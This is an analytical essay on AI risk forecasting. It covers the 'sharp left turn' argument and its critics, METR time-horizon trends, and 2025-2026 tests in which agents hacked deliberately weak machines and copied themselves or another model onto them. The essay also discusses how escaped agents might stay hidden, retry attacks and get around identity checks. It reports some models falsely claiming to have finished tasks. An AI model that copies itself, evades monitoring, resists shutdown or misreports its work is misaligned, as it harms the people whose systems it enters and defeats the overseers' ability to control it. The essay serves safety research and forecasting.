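Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's capabilities suddenly improve while the good behaviour it learned in training breaks down. The turn starts when the AI can apply what it has learned far outside its training, well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It would not need specific training for its greatest feats, just as people reached the Moon even though natural selection never selected them for rocket engineering.

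Soares expects capabilities to carry over to new situations because an AI can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from many tasks. He does not think anything comparable pushes an AI towards the goals its developers want. Training can only reward behaviour in the situations it covers, and many goals would produce the same behaviour there. As the AI becomes more capable, it also gets better at recognising that shutdown would stop it from reaching its goals, which gives it a reason to resist.

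Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire rather than a wish to maximise their descendants. These drives spread people's genes well enough until people became capable of inventing contraception. Soares also imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games to follow instructions and accept shutdown. The systems pass every test, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system's capabilities suddenly generalise far beyond the games, and its training to accept shutdown fails.

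Soares predicts both a sudden gain in capability and a failure of alignment, but only the first would narrow the window. A sudden gain would make danger follow soon after usefulness, with little warning. A failure of alignment would make agents beyond the window more likely to do harm, because it affects propensity. Alignment could fail even if capabilities rose gradually. Soares's argument does not depend on AI improving itself, since humans overtook other animals without redesigning their own brains.

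Christiano argues that developers keep training an AI as its abilities grow, rather than training a weak AI and then suddenly making it brilliant. He also considers natural selection a poor analogy for AI training, and animal breeding a closer one, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and obedience would probably have those traits across today's whole range of human ability, although the breeding might fail far beyond that range.

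Other critics explain the human case differently, and Byrnes summarises their views. Quintin Pope attributes humanity's sudden rise to culture, which let people pass on far more knowledge than other animals can. Language models already learn from that knowledge, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar jump from them. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace point out that most people still want children, which suggests that evolution's "training" partly worked. Beren Millidge argues that alignment should generalise further than capabilities, because knowing what one wants is easier than knowing how to achieve it. For example, people who don't know how to make a deadly virus can still oppose making one.

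Byrnes agrees that evolution is a weak analogy for AI training, but keeps a revised version of the sharp left turn. He thinks Pope overlooks that people pick out the good ideas they receive and build on them indefinitely. Humans have had much the same brains for 100,000 years and in that time went from stone tools to nuclear weapons. In chess or formal mathematics, a computer can judge every attempt perfectly, so AI can improve by practising. Byrnes's sharp left turn is the point at which AI can learn this way in fields without a perfect judge, such as economics or military strategy. The AI would then keep encountering ideas and options that its training never covered, and its goals might change as a result.

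Byrnes expects this transition to be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years, and he expects people to waste that time. When he wrote the post, he thought no publicly available model had the full ability to any significant degree. Models have improved greatly since then, so his assessment may be out of date, but METR found that they remain weaker at work requiring judgement, which suggests that the ability is still incomplete.

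MIRI has not withdrawn the argument. *The Problem*, which Soares and Yudkowsky reviewed, repeats most of it without using the phrase "sharp left turn". It keeps the comparison with evolution and the warning that many alignment problems will not appear while AI is still weak. It puts more emphasis on how briefly AI has stayed at human level in the past. In Go, AI went from never having won a match against any professional to never losing one against the best in about a year. But the rules of Go determine exactly who won, so its history is weak evidence about how quickly AI will become able to escape or seize power.

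### One success in many tries

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that unreliable agents may be more useful to attackers than to companies. If a harm needs only one success, an agent could be dangerous while still too unreliable to be useful, which would put *D* below *U* for that kind of harm.

No employer would want an agent that failed at 99 jobs out of 100, but a criminal might, because the agent can try many times and may need to succeed only once. If each try has a chance *p* of success, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent with a 1% chance of breaking into a computer on each try therefore has about a 95% chance of getting in at least once in 300 tries (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). At 0.1% per try, it would need about 3,000 tries to reach the same 95%.

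The calculation depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If 1% of computers have a flaw the agent can always exploit and the other 99% do not, trying 300 different computers once each still gives about a 95% chance of at least one success, but the chance is only 1% if the agent tries one computer 300 times, because every try after the first has the same result. The attack on the water utility in Monterrey, where thousands of password guesses failed, was closer to trying one computer repeatedly.

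Attackers may also run out of tries. Suppose each failure carries a 5% chance that the defender notices and permanently blocks the agent. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the agent's chance of ever getting in is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%, however many times it is willing to try. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about his own example in *AGI Ruin*, writing that "You don't get 1000 failed tries at burning all GPUs" because people will notice. MIRI nevertheless expects a superintelligence to prepare many ways of taking over at once, only one of which has to work. These plans would not be independent, because discovering one might lead people to look for the others.

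Defenders have the advantage once an agent has escaped and has to stay hidden, because a single mistake can get it shut down. If it has a 1% chance of making such a mistake each day, its chance of lasting 300 days is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A supervised agent can be useful while being much less reliable, because people correct its errors. Suppose it gets one job in ten wrong and a reviewer catches nine out of ten of those errors. Only 1% of the finished jobs will contain an error, even though nobody steered the agent while it worked. An agent could therefore be useful long before it was reliable enough to survive on its own, which widens the window.

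Self-replication weakens this reverse argument. If ten copies each have an independent 5% chance of lasting 300 days, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Copies of the same model may make the same mistakes, though, and investigators who find one will have a better idea of how to find the rest. The reverse argument is also weaker if an escaped agent learns to recover from errors that would once have exposed it.

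Unequal reliability therefore narrows the window more when the danger is misuse than when it is loss of control. It matters most where attackers have many separate targets and lose little when an attempt fails, and least for a rogue agent that must go undetected for months.

### What evidence could contradict these arguments

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and its title implies that such arguments are impossible to disprove. Soares partly conceded the problem in 2022, when he wrote that most of the advance evidence he expected had already appeared, so people who were still sceptical might stay that way until it was too late. But each of the four arguments makes at least some predictions.

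If the shared-skills argument is right, agents will get better at evading security as they get better at long, ordinary tasks, even if developers train them only for those tasks. An agent that could complete month-long software projects but could not get past basic monitoring, even when skilled testers pushed it to try, would be strong evidence against the argument. The claim about wanting is harder to test. A commenter on Soares's post gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that blinded judges liked at least as often as random ones from an American bookshop, and, if so, an 85% chance that an AI still basically as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. Others replied that nobody knew how to measure "tool-like", and that this was almost the whole disagreement.

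If Yudkowsky is right about weak systems, AI will not make the world much safer until it is already able to destroy the world. A major advance in alignment from clearly harmless AI would be evidence against this, especially if human experts could verify the advance and rival developers adopted it. If rivals did not adopt it, Yudkowsky could reply that the advance had not stopped the next careless developer.

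Of the four arguments, the sharp left turn is the hardest to test in advance. The argument is that AI will suddenly become more capable across many fields, and that its good behaviour will break down at about the same time. Soares does not accept correct answers to moral questions as evidence against this, because he expects AI to give such answers before the turn anyway. He said a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a turn. But he did not specify the thresholds, and said only that he hoped to recognise them when he saw them.

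The reliability argument is the easiest to check, because testers can count attempts. If it is right, agents that rarely succeed on the first attempt will often succeed after hundreds. If agents that have failed 50 times almost never succeed later, their attempts are not independent and the 95% figure does not apply. If the reverse argument is right, escaped agents will soon make a mistake that exposes them. An escaped agent that kept itself running for months despite a determined search would be strong evidence against that argument.

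## How fast agents' task length is growing

Whether danger would come gradually or suddenly depends partly on how smoothly agents' general abilities improve. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon, which covers models released since 2019. It measures useful work rather than danger, but researchers can use its rate of growth to convert a gap in capability into months.

### How METR measures a time horizon

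METR starts with self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark. It pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an estimate.

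An AI agent then gets the same instructions and attempts each task six times. After checking the runs for cheating, METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the agent's chance of success *p* to the time *t* that the task takes a person:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, *α* reflects the agent's ability, and *β* is how much the log-odds fall each time the task's length doubles. At a 50% success rate the odds are even and the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the length at which log₂ *t* = *α* ÷ *β*. At 80% the odds are four to one, so the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which log₂ *t* = (*α* − ln 4) ÷ *β*.

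OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures that tdo (2025) quoted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points give a *β* of about 0.56, so each doubling of task length cut GPT-5's odds of success by a factor of about 1.8. On tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, it should have succeeded about 36% of the time.

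The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often take it to be how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. The number of tasks doesn't count towards the horizon either. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

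An agent with a 50% success rate may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Drew Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. When an AI attempted a task several times, every attempt had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% expected if attempts were independent. This weakens the argument that an attacker can succeed by repeatedly trying the same target.

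### The trend since 2019

METR published its first results in March 2025. The frontier horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading model, had a horizon of just under an hour. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) noted that agents of that period could not reliably do even relatively low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance. They usually had the knowledge for each step but struggled to complete many steps in sequence.

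Progress sped up over the following months without any sudden jump. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for task length at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments for much faster progress, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding their use of reinforcement learning. That expansion was a fair test of whether a big increase in training would produce a sudden leap, but GPT-5's horizon was only a little over two hours.

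In early 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The new suite made recent progress look faster.

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with original estimates for the oldest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Part of this acceleration came from the choice of tasks. On the new suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the growth trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. A doubling time for the last two or three years could therefore change by a fifth when METR changes its tasks.

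The data are thinnest for the longest tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take. In February 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because few tasks in the suite were still too hard for the model. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

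Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. After Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours and doubted that her colleagues could build tasks long enough to check it.

In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. A working week is less than half of Cotra's 100 hours but more than three times the central estimate for Opus 4.6 earlier in the year.

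This faster pace may apply only to some kinds of work. The research group Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI capability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. The weakness in judgement that METR found in its November update also suggests that the faster pace may not extend to other kinds of work.

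### From task length to calendar time

With a doubling time, the width of the capability window can be written in months. Let *T* be the doubling time, *H*ᵤ the horizon at which agents become useful and *H*ᴅ the horizon at which they become dangerous despite the safeguards in place. Then

width = *T* × log₂(*H*ᴅ ÷ *H*ᵤ)

The logarithm is the number of times the horizon has to double to cross the window. If agents become useful at one hour and dangerous at one working month, or 167 hours, the window is log₂ 167, or about 7.4, doublings wide. It lasts about 52 months if the horizon doubles every seven months and about 27 months if it doubles every 3.6 months.

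The answer depends heavily on where danger begins, as the following widths show. They all assume that agents become useful at one hour.

| Assumed dangerous horizon | Doublings | Width at 7 months per doubling | Width at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (two working days) | 4.0 | 28 months | 14 months |
| 167 hours (one working month) | 7.4 | 52 months | 27 months |
| 2,000 hours (one working year) | 11.0 | 77 months | 39 months |

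Agents have already passed the first of these levels on METR's tasks. If the second were the true one, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would have used up 5.3 of the 7.4 doublings, and at the current pace the window would close in about seven months. If the true level were a working year, the window would close in about 20 months.

The example also assumes that useful work and serious harm need the same success rate. A company may want agents that succeed 80% of the time, while an attacker may accept 50%. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If that ratio still holds, an agent that can do one-hour jobs 80% of the time can do 5.5-hour jobs half the time. The window then starts at a 50% horizon of 5.5 hours, and its width at a 3.6-month doubling time shrinks from 27 months to about 18.

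All of these widths are illustrations, because no one has measured the dangerous end of the window. That end may not even be a task length. Stealing a model's weights could be a week's work at a company with poor security, but impossible for the same agent at a company that keeps them on a well-isolated network. Staying hidden after an escape has no set length, because the agent has to avoid detection for as long as anyone is looking for it. An attacker who breaks into 300 poorly defended computers may only need an agent that can do a one-hour task 300 times.

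METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. An agent might have a 40-hour horizon for programming and a 24-minute horizon for work that involves dealing with people. This hundredfold difference equals 6.6 doublings, or two years of progress at the current pace. If a dangerous act required both skills, the agent couldn't carry it out until the weaker skill had improved enough.

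### How well the trend survives reanalysis

METR assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that follows the data, and used the same spline for all 26 AIs. The spline is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, which is why the step from 3 to 30 minutes is so easy. They tested the spline by fitting it to some tasks and predicting the results on others, and it did better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures.

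The change mostly affected older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into human time, their plot looked almost identical to METR's after rescaling. This supports the steady rise METR reported, but leaves some doubt about whether minutes and hours are the right units for it.

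The part of the curve beyond the data matters most for the window. Nguyen and Fithian's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and longer tasks may not follow the same line. The 27-month estimate is too long if the curve has another flat stretch between 30 and 167 hours, because an agent that can do 30-hour tasks will then soon be able to do 167-hour ones. It is too short if the curve gets steeper there. Once agents have passed both thresholds, researchers could measure the width in months by comparing the two dates, but to forecast it they have to assume something about the scale.

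METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known, even when it comes from a few attempts or an estimate. Another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and an error in the timings as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

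An error that multiplies every task length by 2.3 would not change the width of the window, because the ratio between its two ends would stay the same. The error would matter if someone had set the dangerous level independently, for example by estimating how long an expert would need to steal a model's weights. A factor of 2.3 would then equal 1.2 doublings, or about four months of growth at the current pace.

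ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those people would have finished the tasks faster than the people who did the easy tasks would have. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the true horizon would be growing faster than METR estimates. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for its data, which could settle the question.

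### Benchmark tasks and real work

The larger dispute is over whether the benchmark resembles real work. METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most jobs, with precise instructions and a clear test of success. Its researchers found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and did much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who knew the project might need much less time.

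Companies have begun to publish results from their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, described how coding agents are affecting the company's research. When researchers gave agents tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, the agents finished 46% of them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is close to a 50% horizon of two to four hours, compared with about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. METR's figure is 10 to 20 times longer, a gap equivalent to 12 to 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

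The gap looks even larger at an 80% success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with OpenAI's data and figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. For the same models, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also estimated that the best model available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies that those estimates were about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

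Naam's ratios probably overstate the gap. Naam inferred the long horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and METR did not measure them, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. The 80% figure is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length, and critics have suggested to Naam that some of the tasks may have been impossible. If 15% of the tasks researchers delegate were impossible, perhaps because the data they need does not exist, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which it might manage only on very short tasks. The gap is probably still real, because the 46% figure is less vulnerable to this problem and also shows a large one.

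Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar result from November 2026, when Epoch AI tested six models on some of its own staff's work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capability index, met the standard it expects of an employee. This counts against the idea that the best agents can already replace a skilled worker for a week, though an agent can be useful without being as good as an employee, particularly if someone reviews its work.

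Agents are less capable in practice than the benchmark suggests, but this widens the window only if the messiness of real work holds agents back on harmful tasks at least as much as on useful ones. Breaking into a computer is in one respect more like a benchmark task, since the agent can tell at once whether it got in, and companies can train agents on thousands of practice versions. Useful office work often depends on unwritten context and a colleague's opinion of the result. For some cyberattacks, then, *D* may be no higher than the benchmark implies while *U* is much higher, which would make the window narrower.

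Loss of control is different because an escaped agent would have to find money and computers in an unfamiliar environment while avoiding people who change their tactics as they search for it. This work is messy and has no automatic scoring, so agents' low scores on real tasks are reassuring about whether they could survive alone for months. If OpenAI's slower internal growth also continues, this part of the window will take longer to close than the 3.6-month doubling time implies.

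### What a smooth average can hide

The time horizon averages over many skills, so it can rise smoothly even when one skill improves suddenly. Suppose five of METR's 228 tasks involve getting past a particular kind of access control. If a new model passes all five and its predecessor failed them all, the overall success rate rises by only about two percentage points, which would look like ordinary progress.

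Agents tend to either always pass or always fail a given task, which makes such jumps more likely. Progress on METR's suite comes partly from individual tasks switching from always failed to always passed. Each switch is sudden, but the total rises steadily because different tasks switch at different times.

A jump in one skill matters most when a dangerous act requires every step to succeed. Suppose self-replication takes six independent steps, and an agent succeeds at five of them 95% of the time but always fails the sixth. Its average score is 79%, and its chance of replicating is zero. If the next model also succeeds at the sixth step 95% of the time, the average rises to 95%, while the chance of replicating rises from zero to 74%. If all six skills had instead risen together from 80% to 95%, the chance would have risen from 26% to 74%, and testers would have seen successful replications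 well before the skills reached 95%.

Task length could also stop limiting agents at some point. Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging job is very hard to divide among several people, while a project that takes a month or a year usually breaks into smaller pieces. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep a project of any size going, with some agents managing and others doing the work. Their horizon would then go from two working weeks to almost unlimited without a large gain in skill.

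Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because workers on a big project benefit from understanding the whole of it. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that don't require that understanding might take two months. But she says it might work surprisingly well for many software projects, since agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do, though it isn't clear to her how far this will go.

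So far the evidence suggests gradual improvement in software skills in general. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other domains, although at different levels, and the large increase in reinforcement learning in 2025 produced no leap. There could still be a threshold for a particular dangerous act. In the six-step example, a tester could see what stood between the agent and replication by tracking the weakest step, but not from the average score of 79%.

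## Self-exfiltration and self-replication tests

Until 2025, researchers mostly tested the steps of self-replication separately, and agents' scores rose steadily. In 2026, several teams tested the whole process on networks they had made easy to attack. In one test, the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in three releases.

### Tests of the separate steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) divides self-replication into four areas, with 20 task families and 86 individual tasks (the announcement also gives a total of 65).

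| Area | Example task | Results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting resources | Open an account with a cloud provider, with simulated email and text-message checks | Good at using providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency, but failed the identity check completely |
| Copying weights | Move a model's weights to another server, past security of varying strength | Struggled with the more realistic defences |
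| Replicating onto compute | Set up a working copy on another machine that can then copy itself | Weak |
| Persisting | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Weak, especially at setting up robust deployments from scratch |

The best of the seven models AISI tested scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but on only nine when AISI used the hardest version of each. The scoring was generous because it measured how often at least one of ten attempts succeeded. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 6.7% of them will score 50%.

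AISI intended RepliBench mainly as evidence of what models cannot do. A model that fails these tasks probably can't replicate, but one that passes each task separately may still fail when it has to combine them. The failures are slightly ambiguous evidence of inability, because models sometimes claimed to have finished without doing anything, or identified the environment as a simulation and refused to continue.

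AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 RepliBench evaluations, and that two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. They were still best at the early steps, getting money and computing power, and worst at setting up copies and keeping them running. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. It also found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

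The 60% figure is probably well out of date, though AISI had not listed a newer replication trend on its blog by late November 2026. Earlier that year, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulated cyberattacks, and stronger models have followed.

### Tests of the whole process

In May 2026 the safety group Palisade Research published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues), the first test in which models broke into a computer and then copied themselves onto it. The researchers gave an agent a single prompt and no further help. The agent had to break into a second machine through a simple, deliberately planted security flaw, copy a model and its agent software across, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered a request. The open-weight models copied themselves. The closed models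 from Anthropic and OpenAI had no access to their own weights, so they copied the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B instead.

| Model | Release | Success rate, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open-weight | 19% |
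| Qwen3.5-35B | Open-weight | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open-weight | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 33% |

Refusals greatly lowered some models' success rates. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs and succeeded in only 15% of all runs. Air and colleagues consider refusals a weak safeguard because they were inconsistent.

The copies could also make copies. From one prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped the experiment. They do not say how often such a chain would succeed. When they tested each copying step separately with Qwen3.5-122B, it succeeded 19% of the time for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

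The targets were much easier than most real ones. Each had a single simple flaw and no monitoring, and stored login details where an intruder could find them. The agent did not have to search for a target, and the target already had chips powerful enough to run the copy. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the open internet would probably be the main obstacle in practice. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought even moderate monitoring might make the results look far less alarming.

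In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, and used a small open-weight model to plan its attacks. The worm had to find its own targets on an isolated network of 33 machines. In 15 runs of a week each, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines and reached as many as seven generations. The researchers had filled the network with common security flaws and given the worm ready-made tools for copying itself, but they deliberately left out anything that would help it hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that ordinary defences, such as patching, dividing up networks and cancelling stolen passwords, would still block its spread.

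*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports Anthropic's tests on cheap devices such as television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, completed the whole process in a simplified test. According to the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, but the devices required no login, and GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the devices were too small to run it.

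Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication and no hacking. He is right that this wasn't strictly self-replication, because the model doing the copying never copied itself. The finding about small models is more informative, since it suggests combining the steps is a separate difficulty. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

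Uuk and colleagues published their evidence review in the same month, but their search ended in August 2025 and so missed all of these experiments. They rate the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", their lowest grade. They had only two studies to assess, and counted RepliBench as evidence against the ability and the other study as evidence for it. Air and colleagues report that an open-weight model in that other study copied itself in 70% of attempts when it had direct access to the target machine.

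Uuk and colleagues gave both studies the same marks for validity, so the low grade reflects the conflict between them. That conflict is smaller than it looks, because direct access removed the obstacles that RepliBench tested. Under the review's rules, the grade would rise to "weakly plausible" if the 2026 experiments earned the same marks as the older positive study. None of the studies, old or new, shows an agent surviving for long while people try to remove it.

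### How steady progress can produce a sharp threshold

Suppose replication takes ten independent stages and an agent has the same chance *p* of passing each one. Its chance of completing all ten is *p*¹⁰. If the agent can try each stage up to three times, its chance of passing a stage rises to 1 − (1 − *p*)³, and its chance of passing all ten rises to [1 − (1 − *p*)³]¹⁰.

| Success per try at each stage | Overall, one try per stage | Overall, three tries per stage |
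|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 26% |
| 70% | 3% | 76% |
| 90% | 35% | 99% |
| 99% | 90% | More than 99.9% |

If an agent gets one try per stage, its success rate at every stage can rise from 50% to 70% and it will still almost never replicate. Raising that rate from 90% to 99% takes it from failing most of the time to succeeding nine times in ten. A tester who counted only completed replications would see very little progress until the agent was already good at every stage.

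Retries make the threshold more gradual but also move it to a much lower level of skill. With one try per stage, the agent's overall success rate rises from 10% to 90% as its chance of passing each stage on a single try rises from 79% to 99%. With three tries per stage, the same rise happens between 41% and 78%.

Retries may still leave people with less time to react. On METR's fitted curve for GPT-5, each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds of success on a given task by about 1.8. Going from 79% to 99% would take between five and six doublings, or about 20 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Going from 41% to 78% would take only about three doublings, or 10 months, because reliability rises more slowly as it nears 100%.

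Retrying helped the worm spread, but only up to a limit. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, puts its success rate at about 80% for finding a flaw, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for copying itself, which makes about 37% for a complete attack. Yet the worm reached 62% of the network, partly because new copies retried machines that earlier copies had failed to break into. If the 37% applied independently to every attempt, two attempts per machine would reach 60% of the network and ten would reach 99%. The worm had a week, so it probably could not have broken into most of the machines it missed, however often it tried.

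Stages can also depend on one another. In the extreme case, a single skill decides all ten, so on any given network the agent passes either every stage or none. A 70% success rate at each stage then means a 70% success rate overall, instead of the 3% expected if the stages were independent. The ability to replicate rises exactly as fast as the underlying skill, so there is no sharp threshold. Retrying on the same network also doesn't help. Real agents are probably somewhere between this case and full independence, since they tend to get the same result each time they attempt a given task.

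Copies can also learn from their predecessors' mistakes. In Anthropic's experiments, passing troubleshooting notes from one generation to the next raised the success rate of setting up a model from 45% to as much as 84%, according to *Claude团队又搞事*, a report by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. An agent that keeps such notes could improve quickly after it escapes, without any change to its weights.

### When one stage blocks the rest

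The ten-stage example assumes that every stage is equally hard. Air and colleagues recorded how often each model passed each of eight stages, and the pass rates for the three Claude models varied widely between stages. The averages below are simple means of the eight pass rates, and each rate counts only the runs that reached that stage.

| Model | Average pass rate per stage | Hardest stage | Overall success |
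|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 78% | Copying the weights (23%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86% | Getting the copy to respond (23%) | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | Getting the copy to respond (85%) | 81% |

The average rose by 8 points and then by 11, while overall success rose by 10 points and then by 65. Opus 4.5 had largely solved copying the weights, but it usually failed to get the copy to answer. If it had passed that last stage as often as Opus 4.6 did, its overall success rate would have been about 60%. That stage therefore accounts for roughly two thirds of the 65-point rise.

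This is good evidence that steady progress can produce a sudden gain in a dangerous ability. Anyone who had looked at the separate stages in November 2025 could have foreseen the gain, because Opus 4.5 was one skill away from succeeding most of the time, but they would have had only three months' warning.

The results also allow a rough comparison with useful work. GPT-5, with a time horizon of a little over two hours, failed in all 47 of the runs it did not refuse. Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, succeeded in 81%. Those horizons are about 2.4 doublings apart, though Opus 4.6's is very uncertain and the two models come from different companies. When targets were undefended, agents therefore became able to replicate soon after they became useful for programming. This means *D(S)* is close to *U* when *S* is close to zero, and safeguards have to provide most of the window's remaining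 width.

A hard stage blocks an agent only if there is no way around it. In 2025 the identity check looked like a serious barrier, because models could not open some of the accounts they would need to pay for computers. The agents in the 2026 experiments never faced the check, because they took over machines instead of renting them. The next barrier is the shortage of poorly defended machines with powerful chips. Zhou and Freeman's work suggests a possible but slow way around that too, which is to split a model across household devices. A 26-billion-parameter model they split across 15 television boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second.

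Self-exfiltration may be the hardest stage for the most capable closed models. None of the 2026 experiments tested it, because the closed models copied Qwen's weights rather than their own. The best public evidence is still RepliBench's finding that the models of early 2025 struggled with realistic defences. An open-weight model can skip this stage, since anyone can already download its weights. A developer's security therefore postpones the danger from its own closed models, but not from open-weight models of the same ability. AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

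### Whether replication is dangerous by itself

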